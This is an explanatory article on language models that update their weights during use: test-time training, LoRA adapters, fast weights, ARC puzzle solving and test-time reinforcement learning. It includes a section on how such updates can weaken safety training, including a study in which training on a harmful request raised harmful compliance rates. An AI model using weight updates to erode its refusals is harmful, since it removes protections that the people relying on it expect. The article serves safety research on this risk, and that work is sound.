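# Language models that change their weights during use: test-time training, self-edits and neural memories, and their effect on safety training

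## Fixed weights, changing weights and what safety training leaves behind

A large language model is a program that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and feedback that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Training usually stops there, and every user's conversation runs on the same unchanged weights.

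Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, call modern language models "typically static after deployment". *Continual learning*, a post by Letta, a company that builds software for AI agents, says the same of commercial models, with the exception of the code-completion model made by Cursor, a code editor company. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a similar approach for Composer, a coding model. The company trains Composer on real users' sessions and can produce a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, every five hours, though the weights stay fixed between checkpoints.

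A growing number of methods change a model's weights during use. Some train the model on the worked examples of a single puzzle before it answers. Others, such as the Titans memory modules, contain small networks whose weights change as the model reads. Test-time training is the general name for updating some of a model's weights on data it meets during use. These methods are attractive because the model can keep learning after release, but developers test the weights before release, and the results may not hold once the weights change. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts serious implications for alignment research "that assumes frozen weights".

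### Loss, gradient and one step

Training measures how wrong a language model's prediction was with the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 44 means that the model's uncertainty was roughly that of a choice among 44 equally likely tokens.

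Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and one choice to make: after "The capital of Australia is", the next token is either "Canberra" or "Sydney". The model gives "Canberra" the probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ that is one half, and the loss on a text that continues with "Canberra" is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. The gradient is the slope of the loss as $w$ changes. Here it equals the probability minus one, or $-0.5$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the parameter against the slope, by a distance that depends on a chosen learning rate $\eta$:

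$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{dL}{dw}$$

With $\eta = 1$, $w$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. Another step on the same text brings $w$ to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. In a real model, each step changes millions or billions of parameters at once, each according to its own slope.

A real parameter also affects many predictions. Suppose the same $w$ affects what the model predicts after "The largest city in Australia is", and the wrong answer, "Canberra", has probability $1/(1+e^{2-w})$. This probability starts at 0.12 and rises to 0.25 after the two steps above, although the training text contained nothing about the size of cities. When this side effect is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases older capabilities. Lin and colleagues suspect that it is hard to prevent because all tasks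 share the same trainable parameters.

### LoRA adapters

Few of the methods in use today update every weight. The common shortcut comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices that multiply the signal passing through the network. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

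$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, $B$ might have 4096 rows and 16 columns. $A$ would then have 16 rows and 4096 columns. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. With rank 16 and 4096 each of inputs and outputs, that is $16 \times 8192 = 131{,}072$ parameters. The full matrix has $4096 \times 4096$, or about 16.8 million, which is 128 times as many. On GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, and the file for one customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, it is practical for a company to keep a separate update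 for each task, and perhaps for each user.

An adapter is also reversible, provided that someone has kept either the adapter, so that $BA$ can be subtracted, or a copy of $W_0$. It also seems to cause less forgetting than updating all parameters. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on specialist text in geography, agriculture, medicine and finance. But a small adapter file can still have a large effect, because the model computes with $W_0 + BA$ while the adapter is attached, and $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W_0$ and can shift every entry in it.

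### Text in the context, notes on disk, changed parameters

A deployed model can adapt to its user without any gradient step, usually through its context, the text it reads before answering. If a user pastes in a few examples of a house style, the model will often write in that style. This is called in-context learning, and it ends when the examples drop out of the context.

Notes saved outside the model last longer. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, so an agent can look up what it found earlier. The model's weights don't change. The memory is ordinary text, so a user or an auditor can read, correct or delete it.

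From here on, the subject is changed parameters. Nobody can read 131,072 altered numbers the way they would read a note. An update can also change how the model responds to inputs unrelated to the text that produced it, as the largest-city example showed. But an update takes up no room in the context, and it may capture skills that are hard to put into words.

The distinction between context and parameters is less sharp than it seems. A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores a key vector and a value vector for each token it has read, and compares later queries with the keys. The softmax, a normalising function, turns those comparisons into weights for averaging the values. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that without the softmax, the stored keys and values can be replaced by a single matrix of fixed size, to which each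 token adds the product of its key and value. One can describe this computation either as remembering a context or as rewriting a weight matrix. Parameters designed to be rewritten during use are called fast weights, and those that stay fixed after ordinary training are called slow weights.

### What safety training puts into the slow weights

The first and largest stage of a language model's training teaches it to continue web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from following instructions "helpfully and safely". The paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, and much later work followed the same pattern. The team hired 40 contractors to demonstrate good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to each of some 33,000 prompts,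 and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, GPT-3 wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and gradient steps made high-scoring answers more likely.

Later methods differ in where the preferences come from and whether they need a separate reward model, but they still change the model's weights. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also locates current safety training in the weights. This training produces dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. The InstructGPT procedure does not reserve any part of the network for them. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on preferences lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension,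 and they recovered much of the loss by mixing in more pretraining. Later training can presumably weaken some safety dispositions in the same way.

Some safeguards are outside the weights, such as safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a provider places before each conversation. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, such instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests on the company's own website. An update to the weights leaves that text in place but may change how the model responds to it.

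Researchers measure refusal more often than any other disposition. The harmful compliance rate, often called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Because a model samples its answers at random, it may refuse a request nine times and fulfil it on the tenth. Antonelli and colleagues therefore drew ten answers to each of 50 requests and had another language model judge all 500 answers. They report the average compliance rate and the any-of-ten rate, which is the share of requests that the model fulfilled at least once.

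The two rates can differ widely. If 10 of the 500 answers are harmful, the compliance rate is 2%. The any-of-ten rate is also 2% if all ten answer the same request, but 20% if they answer ten different requests. The any-of-ten rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience, and it makes rare failures visible. With only 50 requests, however, one request changes this rate by two points, so small differences mean little. Before any update, the models in the main comparison scored between 0% (Qwen3 8B) and 10% (Gemma 7B). Neither rate measures honesty, and a model that refused everything would score 0% on both.

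### Weights that changed before language models did

Irie and Gershman trace the idea of changing weights during use to the 1980s, when Christoph von der Malsburg, and later Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, proposed networks that combined slow-changing and fast-changing weights. According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), no network before 1991 learned by gradient descent to compute quick changes to its own fast weights or another network's. Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of 1991 and 1992 did. For each input, a slow network produces a key $k$ and a value $v$ and adds their product to the fast network's matrix, $W \leftarrow W + vk^\top$. Researchers now call the rewriting during use the inner loop, and the earlier training that shapes it the outer loop. Dynamic evaluation, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2010, is a simpler method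 that keeps training a language model on the test text. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues had the model predict a short segment, took a gradient step on it and moved on to the next. Perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles fell from 66.1 to 44.3. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), Sun, Wang and colleagues adapted image classifiers to pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. Their method rotates the unlabelled test picture by multiples of 90 degrees, takes ten gradient steps on the task of guessing the angle, and then classifies the picture. On a set of video frames, this raised the network's accuracy from 42.4% with fixed weights to 45.2%.

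### Four questions for every method

These early methods have little in common except that they change the model's weights. They differ in which parameters change, what objective drives the change, who supplies the data, and how long the change lasts, and the newer methods can be compared in the same way.

| Method | Parameters that change | Objective | Data | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weight programmer | One matrix of fast weights | A fixed rule, equivalent to a gradient step on how well $W$ maps key to value | The input sequence | One sequence |
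| Dynamic evaluation | All parameters, or a small added matrix | Next-token loss | The text so far | Fades over later segments |
| Test-time training for images | The layers that both tasks share | Guessing the rotation | One unlabelled picture | One prediction, or carried over in the online version |

Hu and colleagues sort adaptation methods in a similar way, by data and loss, but leave out which parameters change and how long the change lasts, which matter at least as much for safety. An update to all parameters can completely overwrite a disposition, while an update confined to an adapter or to fast weights leaves the slow weights as the developer tested them, so a provider can go back to them.

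Next-token loss on a document rewards predicting that document, and it has no term that keeps the model's probability of refusing unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that forgetting can be an advantage. Their online version, which keeps each update for the next picture, beat a rival method that also had to work on the original pictures, on 13 of 15 kinds of image corruption. They concluded that in their setting "forgetting is not harmful and perhaps should even be taken advantage of". That makes sense for a classifier that will see only corrupted pictures. A language model training on a legal contract has no immediate use for its refusals either, but forgetting them could be harmful.

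Whoever supplies the data influences the training. In dynamic evaluation, that is whoever wrote the test text. In other methods, it may be the user, the developer, the writer of a web page the model reads, or the model itself.

A weight change can last for one answer, one context, one user's sessions or every later use of the model. Krause and colleagues made this duration adjustable by having each update step also pull the weights a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back to their trained values. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an update loses half its strength in about 69 segments. The dynamic evaluation in *Mind the Gap* (2021) has no such pull, and changes carry over from document to document. Discarding updates quickly limits how far a bad one can spread, but it doesn't protect the answers given before then. Antonelli and colleagues discarded every update after use, yet training on only the harmful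 request still raised the average any-of-ten rate from 4% to 17%, though the rate barely changed for the largest models.

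## Training on the examples of a single reasoning task

When Sun and colleagues adapted image classifiers in 2019, they had only an unlabelled picture to train on. A puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) provides more training material because it comes with solved examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC to test whether a system can work out a new rule. Each example, or demonstration, is a pair of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns every input grid in the puzzle into its output grid. The rule might be that coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid, or that the largest shape changes colour. The solver sees two to seven demonstrations and must then produce the output for one to three new inputs. It has two attempts at each, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

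*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) lists an average human score of 60.2% on the public validation puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Language models of that time evidently gained little from reading demonstrations in their context. The team therefore also trained a model separately on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answered.

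### One puzzle, step by step

The method starts from a Llama model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. The team first fine-tunes all of its weights on synthetic puzzles made by small programs that generate new grids for a given rule. They do this once, then repeat the later steps for each puzzle.

Take a puzzle with three demonstrations, A, B and C, in which coloured cells fall to the bottom. Nobody has given the model the answer to the test input, so the team makes practice problems out of the demonstrations by hiding one output at a time. The model sees A and B and has to produce the output of C. Then it sees A and C and has to produce the output of B, and so on. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the input and output of demonstration $k$, practice problem $j$ is

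$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big)$$

This leave-one-out construction gives three items. The two visible demonstrations can come in either order, which makes six.

Six items are still very few, so the team also transforms the grids. It uses 20 transformations, including rotations, flips, shifts of up to four cells and a doubling of the resolution, and applies each one to every grid in an item. Counting the original, each of the six items then has 21 versions, for a total of 126 items. Randomly swapping colours could add many more, but the team caps the set at 250 items per puzzle. Two passes over 126 items, in batches of two, take 126 gradient steps.

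Rotating this puzzle by a quarter turn changes its rule slightly, because the cells now fall sideways. The item still makes sense because its demonstrations are rotated too, so the model can infer the direction from them. If the team trained on bare input-output pairs, without demonstrations, the cells would fall in different directions from pair to pair, and the model would have no way to tell which direction applied. That may be one reason bare pairs worked worse in the team's tests.

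Training minimizes the standard next-token loss on the output grids, which the model writes as rows of digits. In the item that hides C, the loss covers C's output and B's output given A. It excludes A's output because no solver could infer the rule before seeing one complete demonstration. The gradient steps change only a rank-128 LoRA adapter, and each puzzle gets its own adapter.

The adapted model then makes 12 predictions for the test input, two for each of six versions of the puzzle: the original, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and three flips. The two predictions for each version use different orders of the demonstrations. Reversing the transformations returns the predicted grids to the original orientation. A first vote picks up to three candidates for each transformation, and a second vote across all of them picks the two grids to submit. The next puzzle starts from the same fine-tuned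 model with a fresh adapter, so no update carries over.

### What the gradient steps added

On the full public validation set of 400 puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. This somewhat overstates the effect of the weight changes, because the higher score also includes the voting, which helped substantially by itself. With a stronger starting model from another project, BARC, the same procedure reached 53.0%. Adding BARC's system for writing small programs that solve the puzzles raised the score to about 62%, slightly above the human average. The combination scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that the public ones may have been in Llama 3's pretraining data.

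To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time, using the 1-billion-parameter model and 80 of the validation puzzles:

| Version of the method | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Loss on the hidden output only | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Bare pairs in place of leave-one-out items | 18 |
| No transformations | 13 |
| No test-time training | about 5 |

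The paper prints some of these figures as percentages, but they add up only as counts. The transformations and the leave-one-out format account for most of the gain. The absolute numbers are probably slightly too high, since the team also used these 80 puzzles to choose its learning rate and number of passes. SEAL, which a later section covers, has the model choose among the same tools.

The test on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, was cleaner because the team used no voting and no preliminary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% without examples and 50.5% with ten examples of each task in its context. After leave-one-out training on the same ten examples, it scored 57.8%. The examples were the same in both cases, so the extra seven points come from the gradient steps. Training on single input-output pairs, without the other examples in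 context, reached only 51.5%, one point more than putting the examples in context with no training.

Results varied widely between tasks. Nine of the 27 improved by at least five points, and some, such as completing sequences of brackets, by more than 20. Accuracy on evaluating Boolean expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the updates help with regular patterns and do little for step-by-step calculation, though they call the question open. A single adapter for all 27 tasks worked better than separate ones, the opposite of the ARC result. In BIG-Bench Hard, the instructions clearly identify each task, and practice on one logic task helps with another. ARC puzzles all look alike to the model, so the updates for different puzzles can conflict.

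### ARC contests and current scores

These were small models from 2024, and scores have changed a lot since then. The ARC Prize foundation runs a yearly contest on the puzzles, in which entries run offline with little computing power. During the first contest, the best score on the original puzzle set, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. ARC Prize (2025) attributes the results of the top entries in both years to combining test-time adaptation with augmented data.

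The 2025 winner was NVARC, from the chip company NVIDIA, which scored 24.03% for $0.20 per puzzle. NVIDIA attributes the result to synthetic data, test-time training and careful engineering. MindsAI, in third place with 12.64%, also trained on each puzzle. CompressARC, the system in one of the prize-winning papers, uses no pretraining. It starts from 76,000 random parameters and trains them on a single puzzle until they describe it as compactly as possible. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reached a much higher score by training a small transformer from scratch on all the puzzles together, including the demonstrations of those it was about to solve. The transformer scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

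A year later, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation". That term can cover search or notes in the context as well as gradient steps, so the scores don't show how much the gradient steps contributed. At least one 2026 entry did use gradient steps. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined a purely symbolic puzzle solver with NVARC's test-time-trained model and reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

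Commercial models also improved on the same benchmarks, with far larger budgets. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% on the ARC-AGI-1 validation puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. By spring 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 83.3% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 84.6%.

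ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The best verified score of a frontier model rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. According to Faisal, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 70.3% and 100% under the same two conditions, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under standard conditions, 81.2%.

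Remembering earlier moves evidently matters a lot in these games, and a model can do that without updating its weights. The software by Zeng and colleagues has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games with the weights fixed. Test-time training seems to have been most useful for small models on tight budgets, conditions the contests create on purpose.

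### Training without worked answers

Most requests to a language model don't come with solved examples. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, instead search a large database for texts that resemble the test text. The model trains on these neighbours with ordinary next-token loss before processing the test text. Hardt and Sun hoped that each text would define its own "domain", so that nobody would have to decide in advance which specialisms a model needs.

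In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with newer models. They searched 210 million sequences from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, books and code, and took one gradient step on each of the 50 nearest neighbours, starting with the most similar. They updated only a LoRA adapter, which had about 1% as many parameters as the model. Prediction improved at every model size they trained, but by less in the larger models.

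A simpler approach is to train on the input itself. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues train a model to lower its perplexity on the questions it receives, without using any answers. They expect a model that is better at predicting the wording of a medical question to also be better at predicting a good answer. They give most weight to the questions the model predicts worst, since it has little to learn from the others. They train only a LoRA adapter. Dynamic evaluation has much the same objective.

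Different people control the training data in each method. The designer of an ARC puzzle supplies its demonstrations and wants the solver to learn the right rule. Neighbours come from a database that someone maintains and a provider can check in advance. When the model trains by minimising perplexity on the input, the user writes the training text. The model may therefore train on a harmful request, and a later section examines how that affects its refusals.

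### Two explanations of the gain

The older explanation is distribution shift. The test data differ from the training data, as the blurred pictures did for Sun and colleagues' classifiers, and a few gradient steps move the model towards the new data. This fits ARC well, since its designer meant every puzzle to be new, but it fits training on nearest neighbours badly, because the neighbours can come from the model's original training data.

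Hübotter and colleagues propose that the model lacks the capacity to represent every concept separately, because the world contains far more concepts than the model's internal representation has dimensions. Concepts therefore have to share dimensions, and a correct response to one interferes with the response to another. Ordinary training produces a compromise across all of them, whereas test-time training can fit the model to the few concepts that the current task needs.

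For example, suppose a model represents three concepts as three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Its last layer is linear and should output 1 for the first concept and 0 for the other two. The three arrows add up to zero, so the three outputs must too, and the layer cannot produce 1, 0 and 0. The closest it can get is 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, with each output off by 1/3. Now suppose the current task involves only the first two concepts. Retraining the last layer can then produce exactly 1 and 0 for them. The output for the third concept becomes −1, which is much worse than before, but the task doesn't use that output.

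Hübotter and colleagues prove a more general version. Let the model have $d_2$ dimensions for $d_1$ concepts. In their idealised example, the squared error of a single last layer for all inputs is on average

$$1 - \frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

where an error of 1 is what a layer that always outputs zero would get. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875. A layer fitted to the neighbours of one input can do far better if only a few concepts are active there. Its error shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, and it depends only logarithmically on the total number of concepts. The neighbours must stay close to the test input, however, because distant ones bring in concepts that it doesn't share.

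The experiments test this on image classifiers by freezing the earlier layers and training a new last layer for each test picture on the 50 most similar pictures in the original training set. The setup therefore involves no new information and no distribution shift. Accuracy still rose from 78.3% to 79.4% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 98.6% to 99.0% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. To check whether a few concepts suffice, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a representation into separate concepts. About 180 concepts were active in a typical neighbourhood of photographs, and a classifier restricted to about 40 of them was as accurate as an unrestricted one.

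These gains are small, and they come from changing one linear layer. The experiments don't show that limited capacity explains a jump of nearly 30 points on ARC, where the adapter changes most of the network and the puzzles are new by design. Distribution shift is still the more natural explanation for ARC, though capacity may play a part, since Akyürek and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model did as well as their 3-billion-parameter model after test-time training. Limited capacity is clearly the better explanation for the gains from training on neighbours from familiar data. If it is correct, the benefit should also shrink as models grow, and Hübotter and colleagues found that it does with both images and text.

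The same experiments show that specialising a layer to one input can make it worse on others. Ten of the layers fitted to individual MNIST digits averaged 36.4% accuracy on the whole test set, against 98.6% for the ordinary layer. On ImageNet, the equivalent loss was only about one percentage point. Hübotter and colleagues describe the mechanism as temporarily "forgetting" knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, but the forgetting is temporary only if someone discards the update. If an adapter stays in place after its puzzle, the model may do worse on everything else, and testing it on that puzzle would not reveal the decline.

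### Time and memory for each answer

Akyürek and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on and answer 100 ARC puzzles using one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. That is roughly seven minutes per puzzle. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. These times are acceptable for a contest or a hard research problem, but a chat user would have to wait for the gradient steps to finish before seeing the first word of a reply.

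Training on nearest neighbours takes fewer steps but requires a much larger store of data. The version by Hübotter and colleagues searches 1.3 terabytes of text. *Reproducibility Report* (2025), which tried to repeat Hardt and Sun's results on several models, cut the number of neighbours from 50 to 20 to keep the running time manageable.

Test-time training also takes extra memory. A rank-128 adapter on the layers that Akyürek and colleagues chose has roughly 300 million parameters for Llama 3 8B. At two bytes each, these take up about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the model itself. During training, the optimiser also keeps two running averages for every adapter parameter, and the chip has to hold the intermediate results used to compute the gradient. Storing numbers at lower precision saves some of this memory, but a version that did so solved slightly fewer of the 80 development puzzles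 (26, against 29 at full precision).

Each answer takes much less compute when many questions share an adapter. Each BIG-Bench Hard task had up to 240 test questions for one set of ten examples, and training and answering took about 15 minutes in all. A provider could save compute in the same way by keeping one adapter for a customer's related requests, but whatever the adapter learned from the first request would also affect the answers to the rest.

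## Reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves

A model that trains on an ARC puzzle's demonstrations has worked answers to learn from, but most problems come without any. A model can still train on these problems with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. InstructGPT got its scores from a reward model trained on people's rankings, but nobody ranks answers while a model is in use. The score can instead come from agreement among the model's own answers, a program that measures the result, or the error messages from a failed attempt.

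### Agreement as the reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) relies on agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, designed it for questions with short final answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes 64 answers to a question $x$. A program extracts the final result from each, and the most frequent result becomes the label $y^*$, whether or not it is correct. Each answer $y$ then gets a reward:

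$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final result of } y \text{ equals } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$ in response to $x$. The update climbs the slope of the expected reward:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r(y)], \qquad \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

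The second formula holds the label fixed, and each step makes the rewarded answers more probable. Zuo and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that first subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. An answer outside the majority then has a negative value, so the step makes it less probable. All 64 answers vote, but only 32 enter the gradient step, which saves computation.

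The model then votes again with its new weights. Training goes through the whole test set 10 times for the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 times for the much smaller AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. Training on every problem updates the same weights, whereas the ARC method trains a fresh adapter for each puzzle.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, made large gains, rising from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On AIME, Llama 3.1 8B gained less, going from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already gone through compute-intensive training in long reasoning, still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

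These scores come from the problems the model trained on, though it never saw the correct answers. Zuo and colleagues also trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with the correct answers as labels, and majority labels did nearly as well. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Afterwards it solved 71.2% of the easiest ones, and its answers to them shrank from about 2,340 tokens to 620. A model that does worse on easy problems than on medium ones may be failing to finish its answers or present them properly, and rewarding agreement among its own answers seems to be enough to correct that.

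### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the question is how many ways five people can sit at a round table, counting rotations of the same seating once. The correct answer is 24. In 45% of its attempts, the model counts rotations separately and answers 120. It answers 24 in 35% of attempts and 12 in the other 20%. With 64 votes, 120 gets the most votes about four times out of five.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give the exact update for a simplified model in which every answer $a$ has its own logit $z_a$, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. If $s_a$ is the answer's share of the votes, $s_{\max}$ the majority's share and $r_a$ the reward, then

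$$\Delta z_a = \eta \, s_a \, (r_a - s_{\max})$$

This example assumes that the votes match the model's probabilities exactly and that $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than a realistic step. The logit of 120 rises by $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.25$. The logit of 24 falls by $0.35 \times 0.45 = 0.16$, and that of 12 by 0.09. The model now answers 120 with a probability of 54% and 24 with a probability of 28%. After two more steps, the probabilities are 71% and 17%. The logit of 24, the correct answer, falls more than that of 12 because the model gave 24 more often. If 24 had started at 45% instead of 120, the same update rule would have made the correct answer more likely.

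*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that this kind of training ends with all the probability on the initial majority answer if the majority stays the same from batch to batch. The majority can change when two answers start close together, because the first few votes are noisy. When Hwang and colleagues simulated one question with eight votes per step, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the runs. Later reversals seem to be very rare. They also trained small language models on multiple-choice questions and continued some runs after an answer had reached a probability of 95%. None of the 1,792 questions that reached this point changed its answer afterwards.

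TTRL nevertheless improved results on AIME 2024, where the initial majority was right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to a "Lucky Hit". An answer that differs from a wrong label gets a reward of zero, which is the correct reward if the answer is also wrong. Because the model's mistakes were scattered, 92% of the rewards were correct. In the round-table example the mistakes are concentrated, and only the answers of 12, 20% of the total, get the correct reward. The explanation is incomplete even when mistakes are scattered, because the one answer that earns a reward of 1 is still wrong, and training on that question alone would reinforce it.

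When the majority answer to a problem is wrong, the model can apparently still improve on that problem because of the updates from other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the updates from majority labels and correct labels on the same sampled answers. In a batch of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76, but the combined update would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of those. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. The errors from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while the gradients from correct labels shared a direction.

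Reward errors that follow a common pattern do not cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the correct rewards, the update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the direction no longer matched. They also expect trouble when training repeats the same problems until the errors accumulate, as TTRL does on a small test set.

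Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such damage by following individual problems through TTRL runs on three models. The share of correct answers fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, but its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

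Two remedies act on the vote. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, and give a small reward to common minority answers. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check the answers, so that a common wrong answer can lose the vote.

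Long training is risky even with a large set of problems. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a small Qwen model trained on about 17,000 problems at first kept pace with a copy trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy declined while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The most stable settings only delayed this collapse until around 1,000 steps. The paper recommends small test sets as a safe application, since training on them changes the model less broadly. "Safe" here refers to accuracy, not to whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

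### One problem with a measured score

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that test-time reinforcement learning is most reliable when the reward stays correlated with correctness. For some problems, a program can score a solution without a vote. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train a model on one open problem at a time. They wanted a single solution better than any known one and did not care about the model's average performance.

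One of the problems used to test TTT-Discover came from a contest to write the fastest program for TriMul, an operation used by the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The reward is inversely proportional to the program's running time, or zero if its output is wrong. The method starts with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model writes 512 programs in eight groups of 64. A search rule picks an earlier solution for each group to start from, favouring those that scored well or led to good ones, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. One gradient step then updates a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and the cycle repeats 50 times. A run costs about $500.

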